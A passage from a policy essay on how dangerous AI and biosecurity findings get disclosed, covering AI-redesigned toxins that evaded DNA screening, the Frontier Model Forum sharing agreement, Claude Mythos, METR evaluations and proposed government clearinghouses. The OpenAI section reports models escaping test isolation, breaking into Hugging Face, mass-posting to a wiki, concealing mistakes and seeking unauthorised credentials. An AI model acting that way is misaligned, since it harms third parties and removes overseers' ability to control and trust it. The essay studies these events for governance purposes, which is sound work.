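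The small numbers may mean that few papers are dangerous, as Harris believes, but they may also reflect weak review. In a 2011 survey she cites, only 11 of 127 journal editors had any experience of biosecurity review. She points out that everyone involved has a reason to let a paper through. Researchers want to publish, colleagues on review committees don't want trouble when their own work is reviewed, and editors dislike restrictions on science.

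Review before funding has had more effect on the few projects that reached it. The health department reviewed four proposals in the first seven years of its 2017 framework. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of the third and rejected the fourth.

Far more than four projects may have needed such a review. Epstein cites a survey of biosafety professionals in which 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. Even so, the gap suggests either that most of the riskiest work was not reviewed or that the people responsible for it didn't know what the rules covered. An AI reporting rule could fail in the same way if developers decided for themselves which findings counted as dangerous.

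### The Paraphrase Project

The closest precedent for an AI finding involved no government order or grant condition. Companies that make DNA to order screen customers' requests so that nobody can simply buy the genes for a known toxin. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann asked whether AI protein-design tools could redesign a toxic protein so that screening software no longer recognised it, although it could still be harmful.

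Researchers working with the biochemist David Baker prepared a test case for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington in October 2023. The Tech (2025), the student newspaper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that they submitted AI-generated versions of the toxin ricin to four DNA synthesis companies, and that virtually all the versions passed screening. Greg McKelvey, who then led biosecurity work at the National Security Council, brought their paper to the workshop and told them they "probably don't want to distribute" it.

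The researchers kept the finding confidential. Their internal report is dated 27 October 2023, according to Horvitz in *The Paraphrase Project*. They then used coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists contributors from two large DNA manufacturers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, and from several organisations that develop screening software. Together they tested the software on a much larger set of altered proteins and improved it. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* says that synthesis companies around the world received the fix.

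The results appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the workshop. Wittmann and colleagues reported that the updated tools caught, on average, about 97% of the altered sequences most likely to have kept the original protein's function. This figure is not directly comparable with the near-total failure in 2023, because the first test covered only ricin and the later one covered dozens of proteins. The work was done entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the altered proteins would have been toxic. The improvement was clearly large, but some dangerous sequences would still get through.

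The published paper explains the weakness and the repair in general terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit body, controls access to the rest. The material falls into tiers according to how much harm it could do:

- The lowest tier holds summaries and other low-risk information.
- A middle tier holds sensitive technical data.
- The most restricted tier holds the software used to produce the altered sequences.

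Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material. Biosecurity experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that requires confidentiality. IBBIS may also release material once it is no longer dangerous, and may hand the archive to another trusted body if IBBIS closes. These provisions answer most of the questions that the government could not answer in 2012, but they do not show how well IBBIS could detect a reader who broke the agreement.

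### What each party gained

Microsoft's researchers were able to delay publication without losing credit, as Breit's physicists had wanted to do in 1940. They published in a leading scientific journal, and the company could say it had found and helped fix a serious weakness. The screening companies had time to improve their products before the public learned of the flaws. Their staff also became co-authors, which gave them a reason to cooperate besides fear of embarrassment.

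Officials got an early warning without having to write a rule or pay for the repair. *Science* got an important paper that its reviewers could assess, although Microsoft describes the peer review as modified. Outside researchers got less than they would from an ordinary paper, because they must apply for the details and promise not to share them. This is a real loss to science, but a modest one if IBBIS approves legitimate requests quickly.

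The two years of silence put the public at some risk, because the protein-design tools were open-source and someone else could have found the unrepaired weakness. But publishing in 2023 would have told many more people about it before any repair existed, so the delay was probably worthwhile.

The improved screening protects people only where DNA companies use it. A new US policy on screening covers only federally funded science, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* calls on Congress to extend it to everyone else. The improved screening therefore has the same limit as the rules on pathogens, because a privately funded buyer may be able to choose a supplier that doesn't screen.

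### Why managed access worked this time

The most important difference from 2012 was that the few organisations that made the screening software could fix the problem. Once they had improved the software, the general finding became much less useful to an attacker. No comparable fix existed for a flu virus. The people who could use the bird flu details to prepare were also spread across laboratories and health agencies worldwide, many of them in countries that expected full access in return for their virus samples.

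Timing also helped. Horvitz and his colleagues accepted secrecy within weeks of their first result and spent two years deciding what to publish. The board saw the bird flu papers only when they were almost ready to print, and the authors agreed to restrictions reluctantly. By then the government was promising a system it had not designed. Before its paper appeared, the Microsoft group had an organisation willing to hold the data and a journal, *Science*, willing to accept the arrangement. The editor of *Science* had asked for something of this kind in 2012. *Nature* would presumably have refused under the policy it announced that year.

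Avoiding a government-run list probably made the arrangement simpler, since no agency had to take responsibility and no country could accuse the US government of deciding who might read the research. But the legal problem may have remained. The National Academies warned in 2017 that researchers who voluntarily accept limits on sharing their results could make those results subject to export controls. A future body that holds sensitive AI findings would need clear legal advice, or preferably an explicit exemption, before sending them to foreign readers.

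Microsoft also had less to lose than most developers would, because it was reporting a weakness in other companies' screening software. In the earlier reporting condition, its expected legal cost, E, was close to zero and its benefit, B, was large. A paper in *Science* would not make up for what a developer could lose by reporting a dangerous ability in its own model.

Like the disclosure of software flaws, this approach suits findings about hacking better than findings about biological weapons. Better DNA screening would block only one step in making a pathogen, so records of tests showing that a model could help make one might have to stay restricted indefinitely. Whoever keeps the records would need funding and legal authority for as long as the danger lasts.

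## What AI developers told each other and the public in 2025 and 2026

Unlike Microsoft in the Paraphrase Project, the leading AI developers disclosed information in 2025 and 2026 that could hurt them, including a jump in hacking ability, faster AI research and test models that escaped from isolation. They shared some of it only with rivals, some with outside evaluators and some with the public.

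### An agreement among six rivals

In March 2025 the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the risks of frontier AI. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, its staff had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to determine what the companies could share and what legal protection they needed. The staff had also tried a simpler arrangement, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

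The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- Flaws, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to break into frontier models or manipulate them, including who might try and how.
- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking or acting autonomously.

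The last category would include the hypothetical model that helps non-experts work towards a mass-casualty weapon. Its developer could warn the other five members, but the agreement does not require it to. SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers are not members and would not be warned.

The main protection is a restriction on how members use the information they share. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, among them designing tests, strengthening safeguards, detecting attacks and preparing for incidents, and all nine must serve safety or security. A member that hears a rival has found a weapons-related ability in its model may test its own models for the same ability, but may not use the information to build a better product. This restriction is hard to enforce, because researchers who learn that something is possible can't forget it, and the Forum describes no audits or penalties.

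The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements also protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Six competitors that share information about unreleased models could start coordinating their launches, which might look like collusion even if they did it for safety. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act exempts exchanges of cyber threat data between companies from antitrust law, but it probably doesn't cover findings about biological weapons. In June, the Forum's director asked a House subcommittee for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*), which suggests that the six companies' legal position was still uncertain more than a year after they signed.

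In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* called the first year a success, giving as examples security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or dangerous purposes in biology and hacking. The Forum hopes to share some of its more sensitive tools more widely without publishing them, a form of managed access.

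The Forum says that members shared information in all three categories, but none of its examples is a dangerous capability finding, and it publishes no count of reports of any kind. Without such counts, outsiders could not tell if participation collapsed. They learned of a collapse in the US government's threat-sharing system because an inspector general published the figures.

Members may well have shared mostly flaws. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so every member gains from hearing about it, and the company that shares it reveals little. Reporting that a model has reached a new level of ability would reveal much more.

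### Keeping peers informed and regulators out

The Forum warns that if sharing a worrying result with a peer triggered a legal duty to report it to a regulator, companies would rationally share less. It would reserve compulsory reports for clearly defined incidents and generally leave early warning signs and near misses to voluntary channels.

This is a reasonable prediction about how companies behave. But dangerous capability findings are early warnings, and under the Forum's approach six companies could all know that a model can guide a novice towards a weapon without any government knowing. The Forum is exploring ways to share with governments too, but that would also be voluntary.

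Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover recent misbehaviour by OpenAI's models. He added that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and called for broader laws.

Lawmakers could meet both concerns by requiring developers to report any sufficiently dangerous finding, whether or not they had shared it with peers in the Forum. Companies might still share a little less with each other, because every peer who hears about a finding is a possible witness if the developer fails to report it.

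Three of the Forum's members have since planned a more formal body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, adds that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

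The companies modeled their plan on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry, and it answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies, however, have not announced what enforcement powers their own body would have. They had first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan, but a draft White House order did not win enough support within the administration.

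A common standard for reporting incidents would be useful even without fines, because it would give each developer some assurance that its competitors will disclose as much as it does. But the developers could write the standard so that it requires little of them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release publicly. Meserole told Congress that it was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of whether an AI system can find and exploit software flaws unaided. Anthropic described the model in a public system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, dated 7 April. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software.

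This was managed access to the model, whereas the Paraphrase Project had restricted access to a study's data and software. Everyone learned that the ability existed, which carries an idea hazard, but only vetted organisations could use it.

Anthropic's announcement probably gave rivals little they did not already have. Meserole cites a 30 April evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 broke through a complex simulated network. OpenAI must have done most of the work on that model before the announcement, which came 23 days before the evaluation. If Anthropic had kept quiet, the world would probably have learned within weeks that AI could do this, and defenders would have had less time.

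Observers disagree about how surprising the finding was. Meserole told Congress that Mythos was on trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best models would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by early 2026. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored about 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. But that test doesn't measure hacking. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

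Epoch AI's estimate is more relevant because it concerns the ability that worried Anthropic. Meserole also represents the companies that build these models, and they benefit if legislators see each new model as expected. But he thought the officials surprised by Mythos had paid too little attention to the trend, and he sensibly concluded that there should be better channels for informing them.

Anthropic alone chose who got access to Mythos. In an essay for Aspen Digital, four employees of the cable company Comcast argue that no single developer should make such decisions, though they do not name Mythos. A developer doesn't know what software every power company or phone network runs, so whole sectors may miss out. Organisations left out can't tell whether they were excluded because of risk or because they lacked contacts at the developer, and a company with early access may win customers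 from a competitor without it. They want published criteria for who qualifies, access in phases and a duty on participants to share what they learn. Comcast would presumably qualify under such criteria, but the argument does not depend on that.

The short restriction on general use ended on 9 June, when Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

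The order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came three days later, under export controls that the Commerce Department administers. It does not look like punishment for Anthropic's candour about Mythos Preview, since it followed the launch of two newer models and Anthropic linked it to a suspected jailbreak. However, the public knows the government's reasons mainly through Anthropic, and two months of news about AI hacking may well have made officials quicker to act.

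### Evidence that could help competitors

Anthropic's other major disclosure concerned AI that speeds up the development of AI. Such rapid progress could outpace safety work and government oversight. The concern with sharing the details is that they might help other developers accelerate too. That also makes it unusually hard to distinguish an information hazard from a trade secret.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) said the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of that information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Anthropic would instead give outside evaluators access close to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, was the first to receive this access. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside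 evaluators.

The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave its evaluators more freedom than METR had in earlier work with developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies let it examine their most capable internal models but decided which non-public details it could publish. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal document, and Anthropic could have blocked the review, though it removed nothing.

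| Work published in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers | Best internal models and private information on their use | Which non-public details METR could disclose |
| October review of Anthropic | Internal version of a risk report | Whether the review appeared at all, and any part of it |
| November assessment of Anthropic | Unpublished test scores, training data and staff interviews | Non-public details, but METR could state where their removal mattered |

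An evaluator's right to point out important redactions is a small but valuable improvement. Without it, the evaluator may appear to have published all its evidence. Similarly, readers of a patent application can't tell when the inventor has left out an essential step.

According to a consultant's account, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They thought AI probably accounted for most of the gain, roughly 80% by their subjective estimate.

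METR could publish these conclusions but had to leave out most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR instead published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

The assessment still revealed that Anthropic's private risk report was less reassuring than its public one. The public report, released in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version placed the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was not false, but only a reader with access to both versions could have noticed the difference.

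METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic announced that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's work played a part, though Anthropic was also studying the question itself.

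Legislators then asked for the missing evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, supported a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. In Britain, the chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. A week later Anthropic refused to give the committee the full report or the omitted information. In the company's published reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) called the information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers, but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

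Both are good reasons not to publish, but weaker reasons to stop a few legislators and their advisers from reading the material privately, since they have no AI company to accelerate. Committees do leak, and Anthropic may have doubted that this one could keep the material secret. But White proposed no conditions under which the committee's members could see the evidence, even though METR's staff had just spent eleven weeks with it. Parliament therefore cannot check METR's reasoning and can only judge METR by its reputation.

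### OpenAI's incidents

OpenAI disclosed incidents rather than capability findings, but the incidents revealed what its unreleased models could do. In July 2026, models that were supposed to solve hacking exercises in isolation found ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. Some then broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and that OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff connected the activity with Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, two days after the alarm.

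OpenAI had been slower to respond earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed a model sending unauthorised messages and getting internet access it should not have had. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, so they rebuilt the affected system and restarted the hacking tests. If a legal deadline had started when "the company" knew of a danger, it would have been unclear whose knowledge counted. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a test.

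OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August, the same day that METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published their own investigation. OpenAI did not name the main model responsible but revealed that it was an internal research model about as large as its product GPT-5.6 Sol. Competitors could learn something from that detail. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused part of the training of its latest models, and that its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold.

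By then the 15 state attorneys general had already used OpenAI's first post against it, yet the company went on to publish far more. It may have reasoned that investigators would get the records anyway and that it was better to publish its own account first.

OpenAI had been less forthcoming about another incident. On 4 September outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. The researchers had reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a post quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such incidents, and that the company was working with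 dozens of regulatory agencies worldwide.

Eleven days after that acknowledgement, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Models had concealed mistakes, looked for login credentials they had no permission to use, uploaded files to public websites and communicated between training environments that were meant to be separate. The earliest incident happened the previous October, although OpenAI may not have noticed it immediately.

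The company also announced a procedure for future cases. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Employees who think their colleagues have wrongly decided against disclosure can appeal to senior leadership.

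Six days is much shorter than Project Zero's 90, but OpenAI sets no fixed deadline on the track for its largest investigations. It expects that track to cover complicated cases involving other companies, so another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall there. Flexibility is reasonable because publishing too early could expose a victim's unpatched flaws, but it leaves OpenAI's weakest promise covering the incidents that matter most to outsiders. Nobody outside the company can start the countdown, choose the track or hear an employee's appeal.

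The procedure also covers only misbehaviour by models. If a model answers test questions as instructed and the answers show that it could guide a novice towards a pathogen, it has not misbehaved, so OpenAI's new deadlines would not apply.

### What the companies got in return

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have received immunity or limited liability for these disclosures. Members of the Forum agree to keep what they share with each other confidential and to restrict how they use it. Anthropic kept control over who could use Mythos Preview and which of Anthropic's secrets METR could publish. OpenAI could choose how to word its disclosures and, to some extent, when to make them, but it had no protection against the attorneys general.

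Other motives must therefore explain most of what the companies disclosed. Commercial advantage explains Project Glasswing fairly well. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release also advertises it, and the organisations that got early access may become loyal customers. But Anthropic gave up two months of general sales, which a company interested only in revenue would have been reluctant to do.

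The statement that Anthropic had met its own threshold was more likely meant for investors. A company preparing to sell shares can face lawsuits if its filings omit important facts, so Anthropic may have admitted this because of securities law, though no AI law required it to. Its decision to invite METR in is harder to explain by self-interest alone. Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down, perhaps simply because he believed it should, and an independent finding of rapid acceleration supported his case.

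The companies seem to have wanted to shape regulation more than avoid it. Kai Chen, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that he hoped the disclosures would help inform shared standards and regulations. The three companies planning their own standards body had first asked for federal oversight. Whoever writes the first workable reporting standard will probably influence the law that follows, and a single federal rule may suit developers better than demands from 15 attorneys general. Fear of legislators is a weaker explanation, since Anthropic openly refused the Commons committee, though that committee has little power over an American company.

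The risk of exposure best explains the timing of OpenAI's announcements. OpenAI announced its part in the break-in five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and it promised disclosure rules the day after outsiders published the wiki posts. In the earlier reporting example, doubling the chance of exposure from 0.2 to 0.4 was enough to get a silent developer to report. Two embarrassments in two months could easily have had the same effect on OpenAI, and may explain why it then disclosed six incidents that nobody else had published.

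That pressure is much weaker for a dangerous capability finding, because an ordinary test doesn't leave traces on other people's systems the way OpenAI's models did. Outsiders see only the findings that companies chose to disclose, so the record of 2025 and 2026 can't show how many others the companies withheld.

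## A government clearinghouse for reports of dangerous AI capabilities

In 2024, several groups of researchers designed government systems to receive findings of dangerous capabilities before they became public. The most detailed was "coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities", loosely modelled on how security researchers report software flaws. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee presented a short version of it to Congress in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (2024). The US government has since taken a different approach, with officials testing models themselves under voluntary agreements.

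### From the test to the warning

Under the proposal, developers, hired evaluators, government testers and outside researchers could all send reports to a coordinator, a federal office acting as a clearinghouse. Companies that develop the most advanced models would be legally required to report, while reporting would be voluntary for everyone else. A standard form would identify the model and describe the tests, their results, the safeguards and the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a competitor or spy could use to build something similar.

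The coordinator would judge how urgent the report was and send it to one of six standing working groups of agencies, companies and outside experts. The groups would cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, hacking, manipulation, and models that act autonomously. The health department would lead on biology and CISA, the cybersecurity agency, on hacking. The coordinator would handle autonomy itself because no existing agency clearly had that job. Each group would check the finding and warn whoever could reduce the danger, such as other AI developers, power companies or DNA manufacturers. The president and the National Security Council would hear of anything that threatened hundreds of lives.

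In one of the proposal's scenarios, which closely resembles what happened in 2026, a developer finds during training that its model has become much better at attacking critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and agencies then use the model to find and fix flaws before an adversary has anything similar. Anthropic's Project Glasswing followed much the same plan, but Anthropic ran it rather than government agencies. IFP, a think tank, notes that CISA still had no access to Claude Mythos Preview weeks after its release. A working group with a designated lead might have prevented that delay.

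The designers expected 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies, and budgeted $8 million for an office of 15 people. Each employee would handle 7 to 67 reports a year, which seems manageable because the working groups would do most of the checking.

### Why people would not report, and the proposed remedies

The designers interviewed 66 experts and found several obstacles, including the legal risk of testing itself. If a model works out classified nuclear information, the tester might face penalties under the Atomic Energy Act or the Espionage Act, although it is unclear how those laws apply to AI. Confirming a result can also be a crime, such as when a researcher makes an illegal drug to check that a model's design works. Under the proposal, the coordinator would develop legal protection with the White House, other agencies and Congress, but the proposal includes no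 specific exemption for these cases. Congress would probably have to write one, since a promise from the coordinator might not bind prosecutors.

Companies also feared losing trade secrets and damaging their reputations. The proposal keeps training methods off the form and relies on a public-records exemption for trade secrets. If Congress didn't make reporting compulsory, the government could sign contracts that limit how agencies use a report and require them to disclose any breach immediately. Kraprayoon and colleagues suggest such a contract could also bar the use of a report in antitrust cases.

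Many employees and contract evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements and had no specific protection if they went to the government. The remedy was a ban on retaliation and a reporting channel staffed by people who understood AI.

Nobody had a clear place to send a voluntary report. A 2023 executive order required some developers to give test results to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, but the bureau had little capacity to pass them on. The proposed coordinator would fill this gap. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the reporting requirement.

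Two of the proposal's choices would undermine the trust it needs. First, every working group would include the Justice Department, in case criminal proceedings became necessary. NASA won pilots' trust largely by keeping most reports away from enforcement staff. Second, Kraprayoon and colleagues preferred the Bureau of Industry and Security as coordinator because it already received reports. But the bureau administers export controls, the same kind of power that led Anthropic to disable two models in June 2026. Their alternative, the US AI Safety Institute, looks better in hindsight because its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), doesn't regulate companies.

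### What governments, rivals and experts should each learn

Kolt and colleagues would give governments more information than the coordinated-disclosure plan would, including a model's architecture, its training methods and details of upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards, but no details of how the developer built the model.

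This division protects trade secrets better than it contains information hazards, because all three audiences receive evidence of dangerous capabilities. If tests showed that a model could explain how to make a controlled pathogen, competitors and outside experts would hear about it along with the government. The competitors and experts need some warning, but probably not the full results. An agency also doesn't seem to need the training methods, since it can prepare a defence without knowing how the developer produced the model.

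Kolt and colleagues would share reports only with developers that contribute their own. This addresses the fear that competitors will receive reports without disclosing anything, though a company could qualify by contributing trivial ones. They also suggest that developers make a payment on joining, returned in stages if they take part in good faith. In the earlier reporting example, staying silent cost 10 less than reporting, with a 20% chance of exposure. If exposure also meant forfeiting the payment, the payment would have to exceed 50 to make reporting cheaper.

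*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, probably at NIST, that would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Companies, researchers and members of the public could report harm that had occurred or was likely, including dangerous capabilities. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone except the hub's staff. Those who let the hub share a redacted version of their report might see other reports earlier or in more detail.

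Early access is a useful reward because it requires little of the government and is most valuable to people who work on safety. However, the hub might pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and only a general recommendation to minimise retribution would protect the companies that had volunteered them. A cautious company lawyer would want a firm restriction on how the reports could be used.

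Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that designers of any reporting system must make. They were writing about incidents, but the choices also apply to capability findings. The table compares the three designs on these choices.

| Choice | Coordinated disclosure | Responsible Reporting | Incident hub |
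|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Early warning | Safer practices and better-informed policy | Learning, standards and rules |
| Who reports to whom | Developers and others, to a coordinator | Developers, to governments, peers and experts | Anyone, to NIST |
| Type of problem | Safety and security | Safety and security | Safety, security and rights |
| How far the danger has developed | Capability, before harm | Capability, near miss or harm | Likely or actual harm |
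| Enforcement | Compulsory for leading developers | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Coordinator can withhold personal details | Possible towards peers and experts | Optional, except towards staff |
| Action afterwards | Working groups respond | Recipients change policy or safeguards | Staff analyse, follow up and share |

Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from mistakes and punishing them. Sending reports to a body without regulatory powers helps, as it did in aviation, but doesn't guarantee success. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete intensely and have almost no unions to help run such a programme.

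Vague definitions cause problems even when reporting is compulsory. When US rules on handing over documents about car defects were unclear, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for the problem it had dismissed. Many experts interviewed for the coordinated-disclosure proposal complained that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were also too vague.

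### Testing agreements with governments

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute on 29 August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project, an unofficial wiki. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI had signed testing agreements by 5 May 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). The tests focus on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

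The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In a document of the same name, NIST calls it industry's main point of contact in the US government for this testing.

Testing partly solves the problem of trusting the seller's description, because officials can examine the model for themselves and may have classified knowledge that the developer lacks. But access to the model doesn't give them the developer's findings, and a small government team with a few weeks might miss an ability that the company spent months drawing out.

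*Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, added a second route in June. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. It was still unclear how officials would define these models, a question that IAPS, a research institute, called consequential. The order doesn't extend the classified tests to biological weapons.

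It also told the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with industry to find software flaws and coordinate patches. The clearinghouse would handle a flaw that an AI model had found, but its remit does not include reports that a model had become dangerous.

The order calls for confidentiality, limits on use, and protection against theft and disloyal insiders, but leaves the details to the framework. Officials finalised that framework in August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still not public on 10 September. The order itself gives developers no right to sue if the government breaks these promises, so they would have to rely on other laws or a separate contract.

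A developer can apparently stop taking part, since the order says it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release. But the developer cannot take back what officials have already learned, and refusing may be harder in practice. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, warns that the voluntary arrangements could become expectations, and TechTarget questions how free companies seeking government contracts will be to refuse.

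Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release. Kolt and colleagues report that some developers had promised the UK government "early or priority access" for safety research. The US and UK institutes published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and the UK institute published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The US centre has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Secrecy may be right for findings about weapons, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests find anything.

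### Spies, staffing and goodwill

A single store of dangerous findings would attract spies, and even the NSA has lost control of its hacking tools. To reduce this risk, the coordinated disclosure proposal says the office should collect only what it needs to direct each report and should have extremely strong security. Keeping training methods out of the store would make a theft less useful, but a thief would still learn which models had which abilities, and that is enough to create an idea hazard.

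Sending reports to many offices is as worrying as storing them. The proposal's tentative group for biological weapons has a lead department and 16 other government offices and advisory bodies, and the coordinator could send a report to all of them at once. If each recipient had a 1% risk of leaking it, as in the earlier EU example, the chance of at least one leak would be about 16%. Kolt and colleagues would let a developer tell only some of the participating agencies. That seems safer for the first warning, and more offices could join once they had something to do.

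The recipient also has to be competent and independent. ABC News described the US centre in November 2026 as tiny and without a permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Being close to the president could help get a warning acted on quickly, but it could also tempt officials to play down a finding about a favoured company or use one against a company they disliked.

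Supporters of the centre reply that these weaknesses are reasons to strengthen it. In March 2026, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* asked Congress to authorise the centre, increase its funding and protect its work from political turnover. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also argued for writing it into law, and described senior officials competing for control of AI policy. A law would make the centre harder to dismantle or absorb, but Congress would still have to pay for enough skilled staff.

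Voluntary access also depends on good relations, including those between governments, so an institute can lose early access without having any dispute with developers. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute before release. It reversed that request by October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

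In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) suggested ways for a government to learn of dangers without waiting for a company to report them. Officials could regularly interview developers' staff, run a hotline staffed by AI security experts, and place auditors inside companies, as nuclear regulators do with resident inspectors. These measures would make it riskier for a company to hide a finding. But a company that had admitted an auditor voluntarily could ask the auditor to leave, so keeping that risk in place would probably require a law.

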